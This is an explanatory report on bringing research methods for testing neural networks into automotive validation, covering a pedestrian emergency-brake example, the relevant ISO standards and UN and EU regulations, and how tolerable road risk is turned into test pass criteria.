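# Bringing research methods for testing neural networks into automotive validation

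## What the tests examine and what industrial validation requires

Automotive validation is how a carmaker shows, before a vehicle goes on sale, that its functions are safe enough for the roads and conditions they will meet. It covers driver assistance, where a human driver remains responsible, and automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task within set limits. Both now rely on deep neural networks (DNNs), models with many layers of learned parameters, to interpret data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Researchers have published many methods for deliberately making these networks fail and for explaining the failures, but most exist only as prototypes. A carmaker that wants to use one must not only get the code to run but also turn its output into evidence that an independent assessor will accept.

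### A network inside an emergency brake

Pedestrian emergency braking is a convenient example because the function is small and one team has published everything about theirs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both hold their course and speed. If less than four seconds remain, the software passes the latest camera image to a DNN, which draws boxes around whatever it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If confidence in the detection is still high enough after these checks, the car brakes at full power.

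The system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for nothing, which engineers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can still avert by braking. They thought the driver would have no chance of averting ghost braking. So a team can't assume that making the detector more sensitive makes the system safer.

Engineers can review the radar code and the rules line by line, for example by checking the comparison with four seconds against the requirement, but the detector contains no such line. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a network may hold hundreds of millions of weights, and that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both standard practice for safety-critical car software, do not work on it. Coverage testing fails because the program that runs a network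 performs much the same multiplications for every image, so one photograph of an empty road exercises nearly all of the code. How the network responds to a child in a dark coat depends on the weights, which nobody wrote by hand. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests.

### Robustness, and who deals with which failure

Robustness is the degree to which a network keeps performing as required when its inputs vary. SMIRK's detector, for example, must find pedestrians of any size or appearance and in any upright pose within 50 metres, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function has to work. The ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only a rural single-lane road on a clear day with the sun overhead, at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and speeds up to 70 km/h. A test showing that SMIRK misses people in fog would therefore reveal a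 real weakness in the network but not a breach of its requirements.

Inputs can change because of natural variation, sensor or image corruption, or deliberate attack. Natural variation comes from the scene itself, such as low sun, fog or an unusual coat. In the experiments of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), even a small change in the height of the sun could profoundly alter how well the perception system worked. Corruption occurs between the scene and the network, through dirt on the lens, electronic noise or a lost frame. Benchmarks imitate it by degrading stored data. *When and How Severely* (2026) cites the RoboDrive challenge, which corrupted the inputs of networks that map a car's surroundings or estimate depth. In a deliberate attack, someone with a motive alters the input. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*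 (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives the example of a sticker on a vehicle that leads a network to classify the vehicle as empty road.

Carmakers handle attacks separately from other risks. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that performs too poorly even though nothing is broken. A typical case is a system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats (ISO, 2022), which a security team analyses under other rules.

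Pavlitska and colleagues consider this division too neat. They argue that the same sensitivity to small changes causes accidental failures and makes attacks possible, and they propose one workflow for both analyses. They have a point about the cause, but the division still determines which team should receive the results of an imported research method. If a method computes a faint pixel pattern that no weather or lens would ever produce, its findings belong with the security team, unless someone can argue that the pattern stands in for something inside the ODD. A paper's terminology doesn't reliably show which side of the division its method falls on. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) found papers using "adversarial", "risky" and "safety-critical" for the same broad aim of producing difficult driving scenarios, whether or not an attacker was involved.

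### Making tests and judging the outputs

Test generation is the automatic creation of test images or driving scenarios, usually to find failures. It can be as simple as stepping through combinations of settings. For SMIRK's image data, Borg and colleagues wrote scripts that combined four walking speeds, seven crossing angles, ten distances and both directions, added pedestrians walking along the road, and repeated these scenarios for eight human figures, producing 4,928 in all. Many research methods instead run a test, measure how close the system came to failing, change the scenario and try again, so that the search moves towards failures. Others alter existing pictures, as DeepTest does with road images.

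Each test then needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the output is correct. This is fairly easy in a simulator, where the pedestrian's exact position is available to compare with the network's box. It is harder with altered photographs. Testers usually assume that the alteration doesn't change the right answer, so the network should still find a pedestrian after fog is added. But if the fog is so thick that no human could find the pedestrian either, the "failure" is an artefact of the rule. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), whose argument starts from traditional software reliability, distinguishes a failure from the oracle's judgement about it, because an oracle can miss real failures and reject acceptable outputs.

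Failure analysis groups and explains failing images so that engineers can act on the causes. A team that knows only that the network missed 300 pedestrians has nothing to act on. Finding that most of them were children, partly hidden and more than 40 metres away, would help it decide which data to collect next.

The remaining distinction is between offline and online testing. Offline testing feeds the network recorded or generated inputs and compares its outputs with expected values. Online testing runs the network in a closed loop, where each output changes the next input. For example, if the car steers a little left, the next camera image shows the road from a little further left.

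In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and closed-loop tests of three publicly available networks that steer a car from camera images. They ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation. Every large error in the offline tests also led to a severe safety violation in the closed loop, but many closed-loop violations occurred without a large offline error, because small steering errors added up over time until the car was in the wrong place. They also looked for conditions under which offline results could replace closed-loop results, and found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

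Those networks controlled the steering continuously, so errors had time to build up. An emergency brake acts once, so the gap may well be smaller there. Some gap will remain, because a detector that switches between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" from frame to frame can score decently on single images and still make the car brake late.

### From the requirement to the road

A research test often starts from a network and a dataset, whereas an industrial one starts from a requirement for the vehicle. For SMIRK, the requirement is, in essence, that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From the "if", Borg and colleagues derived a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision, and from the "only if", a requirement to reject inputs unlike the training data. They then derived numerical requirements for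 the pedestrian recognition component. For example, it must miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss any pedestrian in more than one image.

Component tests check the network against such numbers, using data kept out of training. For SMIRK, the team held back every image of certain human figures, including the only child and the only construction worker, so that the final test images showed people who were absent from the training data. The function then moves in stages from the computer to a car. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the usual stages.

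| Stage | What is real | What it adds for an emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet; an early model runs on an ordinary computer | Quick checks of the braking logic |
| Software-in-the-loop | Executable code, close to the final version | Thousands of simulated crossings at low cost |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Final software on the final control unit | Delays and faults in communication |
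| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole car, with virtual surroundings | True vehicle dynamics under braking |
| Proving ground | Car, sensors and track, with dummies as pedestrians | Real light and real reflections, under control |
| Public road | Everything | Situations that nobody scripted |

Teams follow the order of the stages less strictly than the table suggests. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. The practitioners said that teams return to earlier stages whenever software or scenarios change, and that the stages produce different kinds of evidence and cannot replace one another. One engineer said that a network may behave differently after colleagues convert and compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. Most research methods examine the network in its original form, so their passes and failures apply to the car only if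 someone has shown that the two versions behave alike.

Several organisations share this work. The carmaker is responsible for the whole-vehicle requirement, states the limits within which the function operates, assembles the evidence and applies for approval. A supplier often builds the camera unit together with its network and tests both against the carmaker's specification. The supplier may also withhold the weights and training data, in which case the carmaker needs its help to run any method that requires access to the network's internals. Tool vendors provide the simulators and test rigs. For instance, dSPACE's *digital homologation* page describes simulation models for software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests. Vendors can document what a tool does, but the team using it must show that it suits the purpose.

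The assessor judges whether the evidence is sufficient and takes no part in building the system. Assessors may work in an independent department of the company or for an outside body. For legal approval, the assessor is an authority or its technical service (a test organisation acting on the authority's behalf). Under the European Commission's rules, the authority must conduct or witness certain tests itself, and a system cannot be approved on simulation alone. Assessors also influence the work long before they review it. Borg and colleagues, for example, specified that the data must contain negative as well as positive examples, partly to forestall assessors' questions. Data for an object detector typically meet this requirement without extra effort, because the parts of an image that show no pedestrian already count as negative examples.

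### Finding failures and supporting a claim

Most of the difficulty in moving a method from a paper into this pipeline comes from a difference in purpose that software engineers described long before cars used DNNs. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which aims at confidence that the software is reliable. Zhao compares the two to driving practice and the driving examination. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether to issue a licence and would learn little from a count of the learner's practice mistakes.

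Research on test generation focuses almost entirely on finding failures. Of the 17 papers that Song, Nouri and colleagues selected for engineers at Volvo Cars, 16 generated critical scenarios and one dealt with the completeness of testing. Generators are also judged by how well they find failures. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), for example, ranks them by falsification rate, the share of runs that contain at least one failing test. This is a sensible way to compare search tools, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use.

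The arithmetic is short. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ comes up in operation, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure is then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,F(x).$$

A failure search looks for situations where $F(x)=1$ and usually ignores $P(x)$.

A hypothetical emergency brake has SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres, but its ODD includes low sun. A new method generates 1,000 images of pedestrians against low sun, and the network misses 400 of them. A rival method with the same budget produces 150 misses. The new method finds more failures, and a paper presenting it deserves publication, but the 400 misses don't show whether the network meets its requirement. That also depends on how often the brake encounters pedestrians against low sun. If the network misses 40% of those pedestrians and 3% of all others, its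 overall miss rate is about 3.4% when low sun accounts for 1% of encounters, which meets the requirement, but 10.4% when low sun accounts for 20%, which does not.

An outsider could not check the result from the published count either. An assessor would want to know which version of the network produced each miss, how the generator made the image, whether such glare can occur on that camera, and who judged it to be a miss.

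The 400 misses are still useful, and dismissing them as rare would also be a mistake. The SOTIF process includes a deliberate search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and low sun behind a pedestrian is now a known one, which the validation team must evaluate and perhaps design against. Because a miss could kill a pedestrian, severity matters as well as frequency. Borg and colleagues drew their safety evidence from systematic grids of test cases and saw search techniques as a useful complement for pinpointing weaknesses.

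A single campaign can sometimes serve both purposes. Engineers can draw test situations with known probabilities $Q(x)$ that favour difficult cases, multiply each failure by $P(x)/Q(x)$, and average over all tests. The result is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in operation, provided that $Q$ leaves out no situation in which the system can fail. Zhao mentions this technique, importance sampling, as a way to combine the two purposes. However, engineers need to know both probabilities. A search that adapts towards failure seldom provides a usable $Q(x)$, and few companies could justify an estimate of $P(x)$ for a situation like low sun behind a half-hidden child.

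## Which rules apply and who checks compliance

An assessor reviewing the 400 low-sun misses would want to know which law, standard or contract applies to them. A team can work this out before testing. Law comes first, because the car must comply with it to go on sale. Which law applies depends on whether a human driver supervises the function and where the carmaker will sell the car. Technical standards come next. Different standards cover different causes of harm, so the team has to ask what could make this function dangerous. Contracts come last, and they often make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier.

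UN Regulation No. 152, three ISO documents and any requirements in the carmaker's supplier contracts apply to an automatic pedestrian-braking system on a passenger car sold in Europe. More rules apply to a driverless taxi, and some of them were not yet in force in December 2026. The standards are the better place to start reading, because assessors take much of their vocabulary from them.

### Malfunctions, weak performance and trained models

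ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A memory fault that corrupts the camera image falls under it, and so does a programming error in the braking logic. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm (C1 to C3). A table in the standard turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or into QM, for "quality management", if no ASIL applies. Adding the class numbers reproduces the table:

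$$S+E+C = 7,\ 8,\ 9,\ 10 \;\rightarrow\; \text{ASIL A, B, C, D}$$

Any lower sum gives QM.

The ASIL determines how rigorous the testing must be. Testers derive cases from the safety requirements, inject faults and measure how much of the code their tests exercise, with stricter coverage measures at higher levels. These demands suit the radar code and the plausibility rules better than the network. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. Its successor is at an early stage, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is a working draft.

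ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Once low sun behind a pedestrian is a known hazardous scenario, for example, the team can improve the network, add a sensor or exclude low sun from the ODD. Under the standard, the team tests the system in each known hazardous scenario and shows that the remaining risk is tolerable. It also looks for unknown hazardous scenarios, using random tests, searches or long drives, until it can argue that few remain. Research methods that find failures can be used directly for this exploration, but a search that finds none may have covered the wrong scenarios.

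Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that a component without an ASIL can still need SOTIF work, though teams sometimes assume otherwise. In their example, from the chip supplier Qualcomm, a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways offers to take over the steering on a similar road beside one, because the perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway. Under ISO 26262, the team rated the unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, which gives QM (no ASIL), so the feature needed no safe state. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, leaves exposure out of its first screening. It calls for a closer look at the residual risk of any hazard with severity and controllability both above zero, which includes this one.

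The example shows why the rarity of low sun can lower an ASIL without taking low sun off the SOTIF list. It doesn't show that the feature is unsafe, because Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that its residual risk exceeded the acceptance criterion.

Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither standard mentions DNNs explicitly. They compared standards against five weaknesses of such networks, including poor generalisation and poor robustness, and found that ISO 26262 addresses none of them. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to fill the gap. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. It complements the two older standards rather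 than replacing them.

Its testing requirements are broader than theirs. ISO's published contents list has separate parts on testing the AI component, testing it after integration, choosing between virtual and physical tests, and validating the safety of the AI system. Another part covers the use of test results in safety analysis, which gives failure analysis a formal place in the process. A separate chapter covers data. Abbaspour and colleagues stress the two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements, so a team that reports that its network misses children at dusk should be able to point to the dataset requirement for such images.

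In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, published a month before ISO/PAS 8800, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argued that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in dealing with data and with the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses much of this criticism. They also pointed out that fine-tuning a pre-trained network changes its weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. That is still true, so a supplier can't reuse the test results of a base network for the version it delivers.

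The specification doesn't go into the details of particular AI techniques such as DNNs, so a team importing a research method must make its own argument that a given test generator is adequate. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as a generator that relies on a neural network. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, so its clauses may change during a vehicle project that starts now.

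The hypothetical brake's 400 misses fall under ISO 21448 because no component failed, and under ISO/PAS 8800 because a trained model caused them. ISO 26262 would also apply if a faulty memory cell had altered the weights.

### Extra standards when nobody supervises

Two further documents apply only to automated driving. One is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which gives guidance on showing that a level 3 or 4 ADS is safe. At level 3 a person must take over when the system prompts them, while at level 4 the system doesn't need anyone to take over within its ODD. The document covers design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment, so test results should fit into an account of the whole vehicle, which a component test campaign can't supply alone. It exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before its publication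 in April 2025, and ISO had marked it for revision by December of that year.

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. It centres on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes how this approach differs from the organisation's traditional standards. In the comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues, UL 4600 addressed all five DNN weaknesses. It also requires a test team to explain why a test campaign supports each safety claim that relies on it.

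All these documents are voluntary, but they gain force indirectly when a carmaker writes them into a contract or a court asks whether the developers followed accepted practice. Law can also draw on them. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires safety assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448, so a carmaker that ignored both standards would have to explain its work to assessors trained in them.

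### The law for driver assistance

UN vehicle regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). Regulation No. 152 governs emergency braking on passenger cars and light vans, and Regulation No. 131 governs it on heavy vehicles. Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment, including steering assistance. Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed for long periods under the driver's supervision. The UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) entered into force on 22 September 2024. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that carmakers show compliance with it through scenario-based tests, with particular attention to how the car monitors the driver.

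Regulation No. 152 prescribes track tests in which the car approaches a pedestrian dummy and must brake enough to stay below a set impact speed. The test conditions rule out driving towards or away from a low sun, so a braking system could pass every prescribed pedestrian test and still miss 40% of people against low sun. The 400 misses have little bearing on those tests and belong in the SOTIF evidence. A team that files them under the wrong document may conclude that nobody needs them.

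### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

The texts require much the same evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft's requirements. A manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers development, production and operation, with periodic internal and external audits. It must present a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.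 Authorities judge whether the test environments, including simulators, are suitable, and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The rules set hardly any numerical requirements. One requirement in the draft reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and the general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. At a WP.29 session in March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore use research methods, since no list of approved techniques excludes them, but they must justify every method and threshold themselves.

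Assessment practice is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN regulatory documents, lists a British paper of September 2026 that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. A guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027. Japan has asked for a review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision, because they are opaque and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. A second drafting phase runs until January 2029. A team working under these rules would do well to agree its evidence plan early with the assessing authority.

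Regulation No. 185 was not in force on 5 December 2026. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, on or about 30 January 2027. It will not bind parties that have objected or have said that they will not apply it from that date.

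Press reports gave conflicting dates for entry into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected within about a month of the June vote, but the notification rules this out for Regulation No. 185. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027, which is consistent with the notification.

GTR No. 26 has no such waiting period, but it does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a vote establishes a GTR, and each party then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it. A party that cannot do so notifies WP.29 of the reason. Sidley thought the United States was very unlikely to adopt it. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until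 31 July 2027.

China is going further than the UN text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported plans for mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4. *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026) reported that the drafters had finished by June, had added uniform test scenarios, and were seeking approval. Evidence based on a manufacturer's own scenarios may therefore need to be supplemented in China.

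### European law and the AI Act

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's binding rules for fully automated vehicles, originally allowed only small series, up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year for passenger cars. The EU has begun to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, according to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Once UN Regulation No. 185 is in force, the EU can bring it into its own approval system, where UN regulations serve either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

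The EU AI Act of 2024 affects cars mostly indirectly. It requires transparency, robustness and human oversight for high-risk AI, but Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, including these duties. Section B lists the vehicle approval regulations. The Commission must instead take the duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the Act as mandating the duties for high-risk uses such as automated driving, which is too simple for type-approved vehicles.

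The Digital Omnibus amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the 2024 exemption, neither date creates a direct testing duty for the pedestrian brake. A carmaker should still confirm the exemption in the current consolidated text, because this conclusion depends on the wording of one article.

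### Who checks

An assessor inside the company is usually the first to check compliance. Under ISO 26262, how independent the assessor must be depends on the ASIL. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the item, including its management and release authority. An internal assessor sees weak evidence early, when the team can still repeat a test campaign.

A certification body is an outside organisation, normally private, that a company pays to judge a process, component or tool against a standard. A technical service works for an approval authority, the public body that grants approval, such as the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt in Germany. The authority must designate the service first. For automated driving, the EU requires the authority or its technical service to carry out the assessment. Some firms, such as the German TÜV companies, both certify products against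 ISO 26262 and act as technical services.

A certificate states that something conforms to a standard. A camera supplier can obtain one long before any car exists, but it doesn't permit anyone to sell a car. For that, the carmaker needs type approval, a legal decision that the vehicle type meets a named regulation. An authority may accept a certificate as evidence but must still reach its own decision. An approved car may also contain a network that nobody has assessed against ISO/PAS 8800. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead, so no authority examines the evidence before sale.

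Suppliers would like to avoid repeated assessments. A paper from Britain's transport ministry and its approval authority, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses approving an ADS as a separate unit rather than as part of a particular car. This could reduce the repetition, but the ministry and the authority also expected withheld information, unclear legal responsibility and difficulty in splitting the requirements. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) welcomed the new rules as a clearer path for perception systems and validation tools. In September, however, CLEPA, which represents suppliers, joined vehicle manufacturers in opposing a proposal that one authority should issue both the management-system certificates and the vehicle approval. They feared that authorities would end up approving the same management system two or three times.

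| Rule | Scope | Legal force on 5 December 2026 | Demand on test evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Voluntary; often contractual | Requirement-based tests, fault injection and code coverage, graded by ASIL | Independent assessor; optionally a certification body |
| ISO 21448 | Weak performance and foreseeable misuse, with nothing broken | Voluntary; often contractual | Tests of known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Independent assessor; optionally a certification body |
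| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI elements in production vehicles | Voluntary; under revision | Tests of the AI component and system, linked to data requirements | Independent assessor; optionally a certification body |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | ADS of levels 3 and 4 | Voluntary; under revision | Evidence on the whole ADS, including after deployment | Independent assessor |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles without human supervision | Voluntary | Reasons why each result supports its safety claim | Independent assessor |
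| UN R152 and R131 | Emergency braking on light and heavy vehicles | In force where a country applies them | Prescribed track tests | Technical service and approval authority |
| UN R79 and R171 | Steering equipment; sustained driver assistance | In force where a country applies them | Tests of the function, with driver monitoring under R171 | Technical service and approval authority |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | ADS of fully automated vehicles | Binding in the EU | Safety evidence from simulation and physical tests | Technical service and approval authority |
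| UN R185 | ADS, under the 1958 agreement | Not in force; objections possible until about 30 January 2027 | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring | Auditors, technical service and approval authority |
| UN GTR No. 26 | ADS, under the 1998 agreement | Established; binds carmakers only through national law | Much the same as UN R185 | Depends on national law |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI | Mostly indirect for type-approved vehicles | None directly; may shape later vehicle rules | Approval authority, under those later rules |

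## Setting pass criteria and the amount of testing

The rules contain hardly any numerical limits, so a carmaker has to work out for itself how often a network may be wrong. It has to convert a tolerable level of harm on the road, such as a number of collisions per million kilometres, into a criterion a test engineer can check, such as "no miss in 30,000 pedestrian encounters". This conversion depends on assumptions about traffic, drivers and the car's other sensors, and a wrong assumption can change the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

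### From tolerable risk to a threshold for the network

ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable for the whole vehicle, from the validation target, a measurable value used to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) worked through the standard's example of an emergency brake. The hazard is ghost braking, in which the car brakes for no reason and the car behind can run into it. Under the criterion, ghost braking may not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The human figure comes from traffic statistics and is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions.

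Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Suppose drivers cause one rear-end collision per 2 million km and the carmaker adds a safety factor of 2. The system may then cause one collision per 4 million km. Most ghost braking does no harm, however, because nobody is close behind or the driver behind stops in time. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to allow for this:

$$R_{\text{braking}} = \frac{A_{\text{harm}}}{P(\text{exposed})\;P(\text{not controlled})\;P(\text{severe enough})}$$

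Here $A_{\text{harm}}$ is the tolerable rate of harm and $R_{\text{braking}}$ the tolerable rate of ghost braking. Each probability is conditional on the event before it. If another car follows closely in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, and every collision counts as harm, the tolerable rate of ghost braking is once per 80,000 km. The formula assumes that only one kind of hazardous behaviour leads to the harm. If unwanted steering can cause the same collisions, the team has to add the rates of harm from both.

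The tolerable rate determines the validation target. To show with 95% confidence that ghost braking happens less than once per 80,000 km, the test fleet must drive about 240,000 km without a single case, on routes that represent where customers will drive. If the team had treated every ghost braking as a collision, the distance would have been 12 million km.

The next step is to work out how often the network may be wrong. Suppose the brake works like SMIRK, which runs the camera network only after a radar alarm, and the radar raises one false alarm every 100 km. That makes 800 false alarms in 80,000 km, and the network may confirm a non-existent pedestrian in at most one of them. The team has to measure this error rate on images taken during false radar alarms rather than on ordinary road images, because a signpost that produces a radar echo may also look like a person to the camera.

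Tracking objects across frames changes the allowed error rate again. If the car brakes only when the network reports a pedestrian in three consecutive frames, and errors in those frames are independent, the network can be wrong in up to 10.8% of single frames, since $0.108^3$ is about 1/800. If an error in one frame always repeats in the next two, the limit is 0.125%. These limits differ by a factor of 86, and a test on unrelated still images can't show which is closer to correct.

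The pass criterion for the campaign could therefore be that the network confirms none of 2,400 independent false radar alarms as a pedestrian. At one alarm per 100 km, a fleet needs 240,000 km to collect them, the same distance as the vehicle test. The breakdown saves driving only if the team can get the alarms elsewhere, for example from recordings made by an earlier model. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the team must then show that the old and new cars produce the same mix of alarms, and they know of no established method for correcting the figures if the mixes differ. If the team knows the alarm rate and the network's error rate with 95% confidence each, it can be sure of only 90% confidence for the two rates multiplied together.

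For missed pedestrians, the risk depends on how the car's own driver reacts. If drivers would brake in time in nine cases out of ten, the network can miss ten times as many pedestrians as it could in a driverless car at the same risk. A team that relies on this needs evidence about drivers who are used to automatic braking, since they may pay less attention than drivers without it.

### The step that ISO/PAS 8800 takes for granted

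In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object that the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 on testing an AI component presuppose a vehicle-level criterion that somebody has already broken down into error rates and assigned to the component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They argue that this has usually not happened for automated driving at level 3 and above. ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception network because it will always make some. ISO 21448 recommends the breakdown but is vague about how to do it. A supplier could therefore test thoroughly against a target that nobody had derived from a risk. Aviation has a similar gap. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), several aviation guidelines give no examples of turning system safety objectives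 into performance requirements for a component.

The objection is sound, though slightly overstated. Betschinske and colleagues show that the annexes of ISO 21448 contain formulas for exposure, driver reaction and redundant sensors. But engineers lack guidance on using them and, above all, the data to put into them. Werling and colleagues also limit their objection to systems without a supervising driver. For a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limit on steering force prevents movements the driver could not correct. The carmaker might then tolerate one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can demonstrate.

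Their own proposal is the framework that BMW used to develop its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and to get it approved. It treats each hazardous scenario separately. In one example, the vehicle ahead steers around a stopped car that juts into the lane, and the automated car must react. Fleet data show one such scenario per 50 hours. Without a reaction there is always a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the carmaker allows this scenario one fatal accident per billion hours, the system may fail with a probability of at most

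$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5\times10^{-7},$$

or once in 2 million encounters. Nobody can stage the scenario that often on a test track, so the design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brakes when any two of them detect the obstacle. The engineers test each sensor separately and estimate its failure probability as

$$\hat p = \frac{n_f+1}{n+2},$$

where $n_f$ is the number of failures in $n$ trials. If the sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials, the estimates are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The vote fails when at least two sensors fail, which has a probability of $1.1\times10^{-5}$ if their failures are independent. Werling and colleagues calculate that tests of the complete system would need about 100 times as much data to reach the same estimate.

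For the blocked lane, the paper prints the three sensor estimates as $10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, ten times too small. With these values, the vote would fail once in about 9 million encounters and easily meet the requirement. With the correct values, it would fail once in about 91,000 and miss the requirement by a factor of 22. The error doesn't affect the method, but an assessor should recalculate such figures, because multiplying two estimates that are each off by a factor of 10 gives a result that is off by a factor of 100.

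The estimate is also an average over all plausible failure rates, not an upper bound. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the estimate is 0.1%, whereas the 95% upper bound is 0.3%. An average is reasonable for adding up risks across scenarios, but a team shouldn't present it as a claim with 95% confidence.

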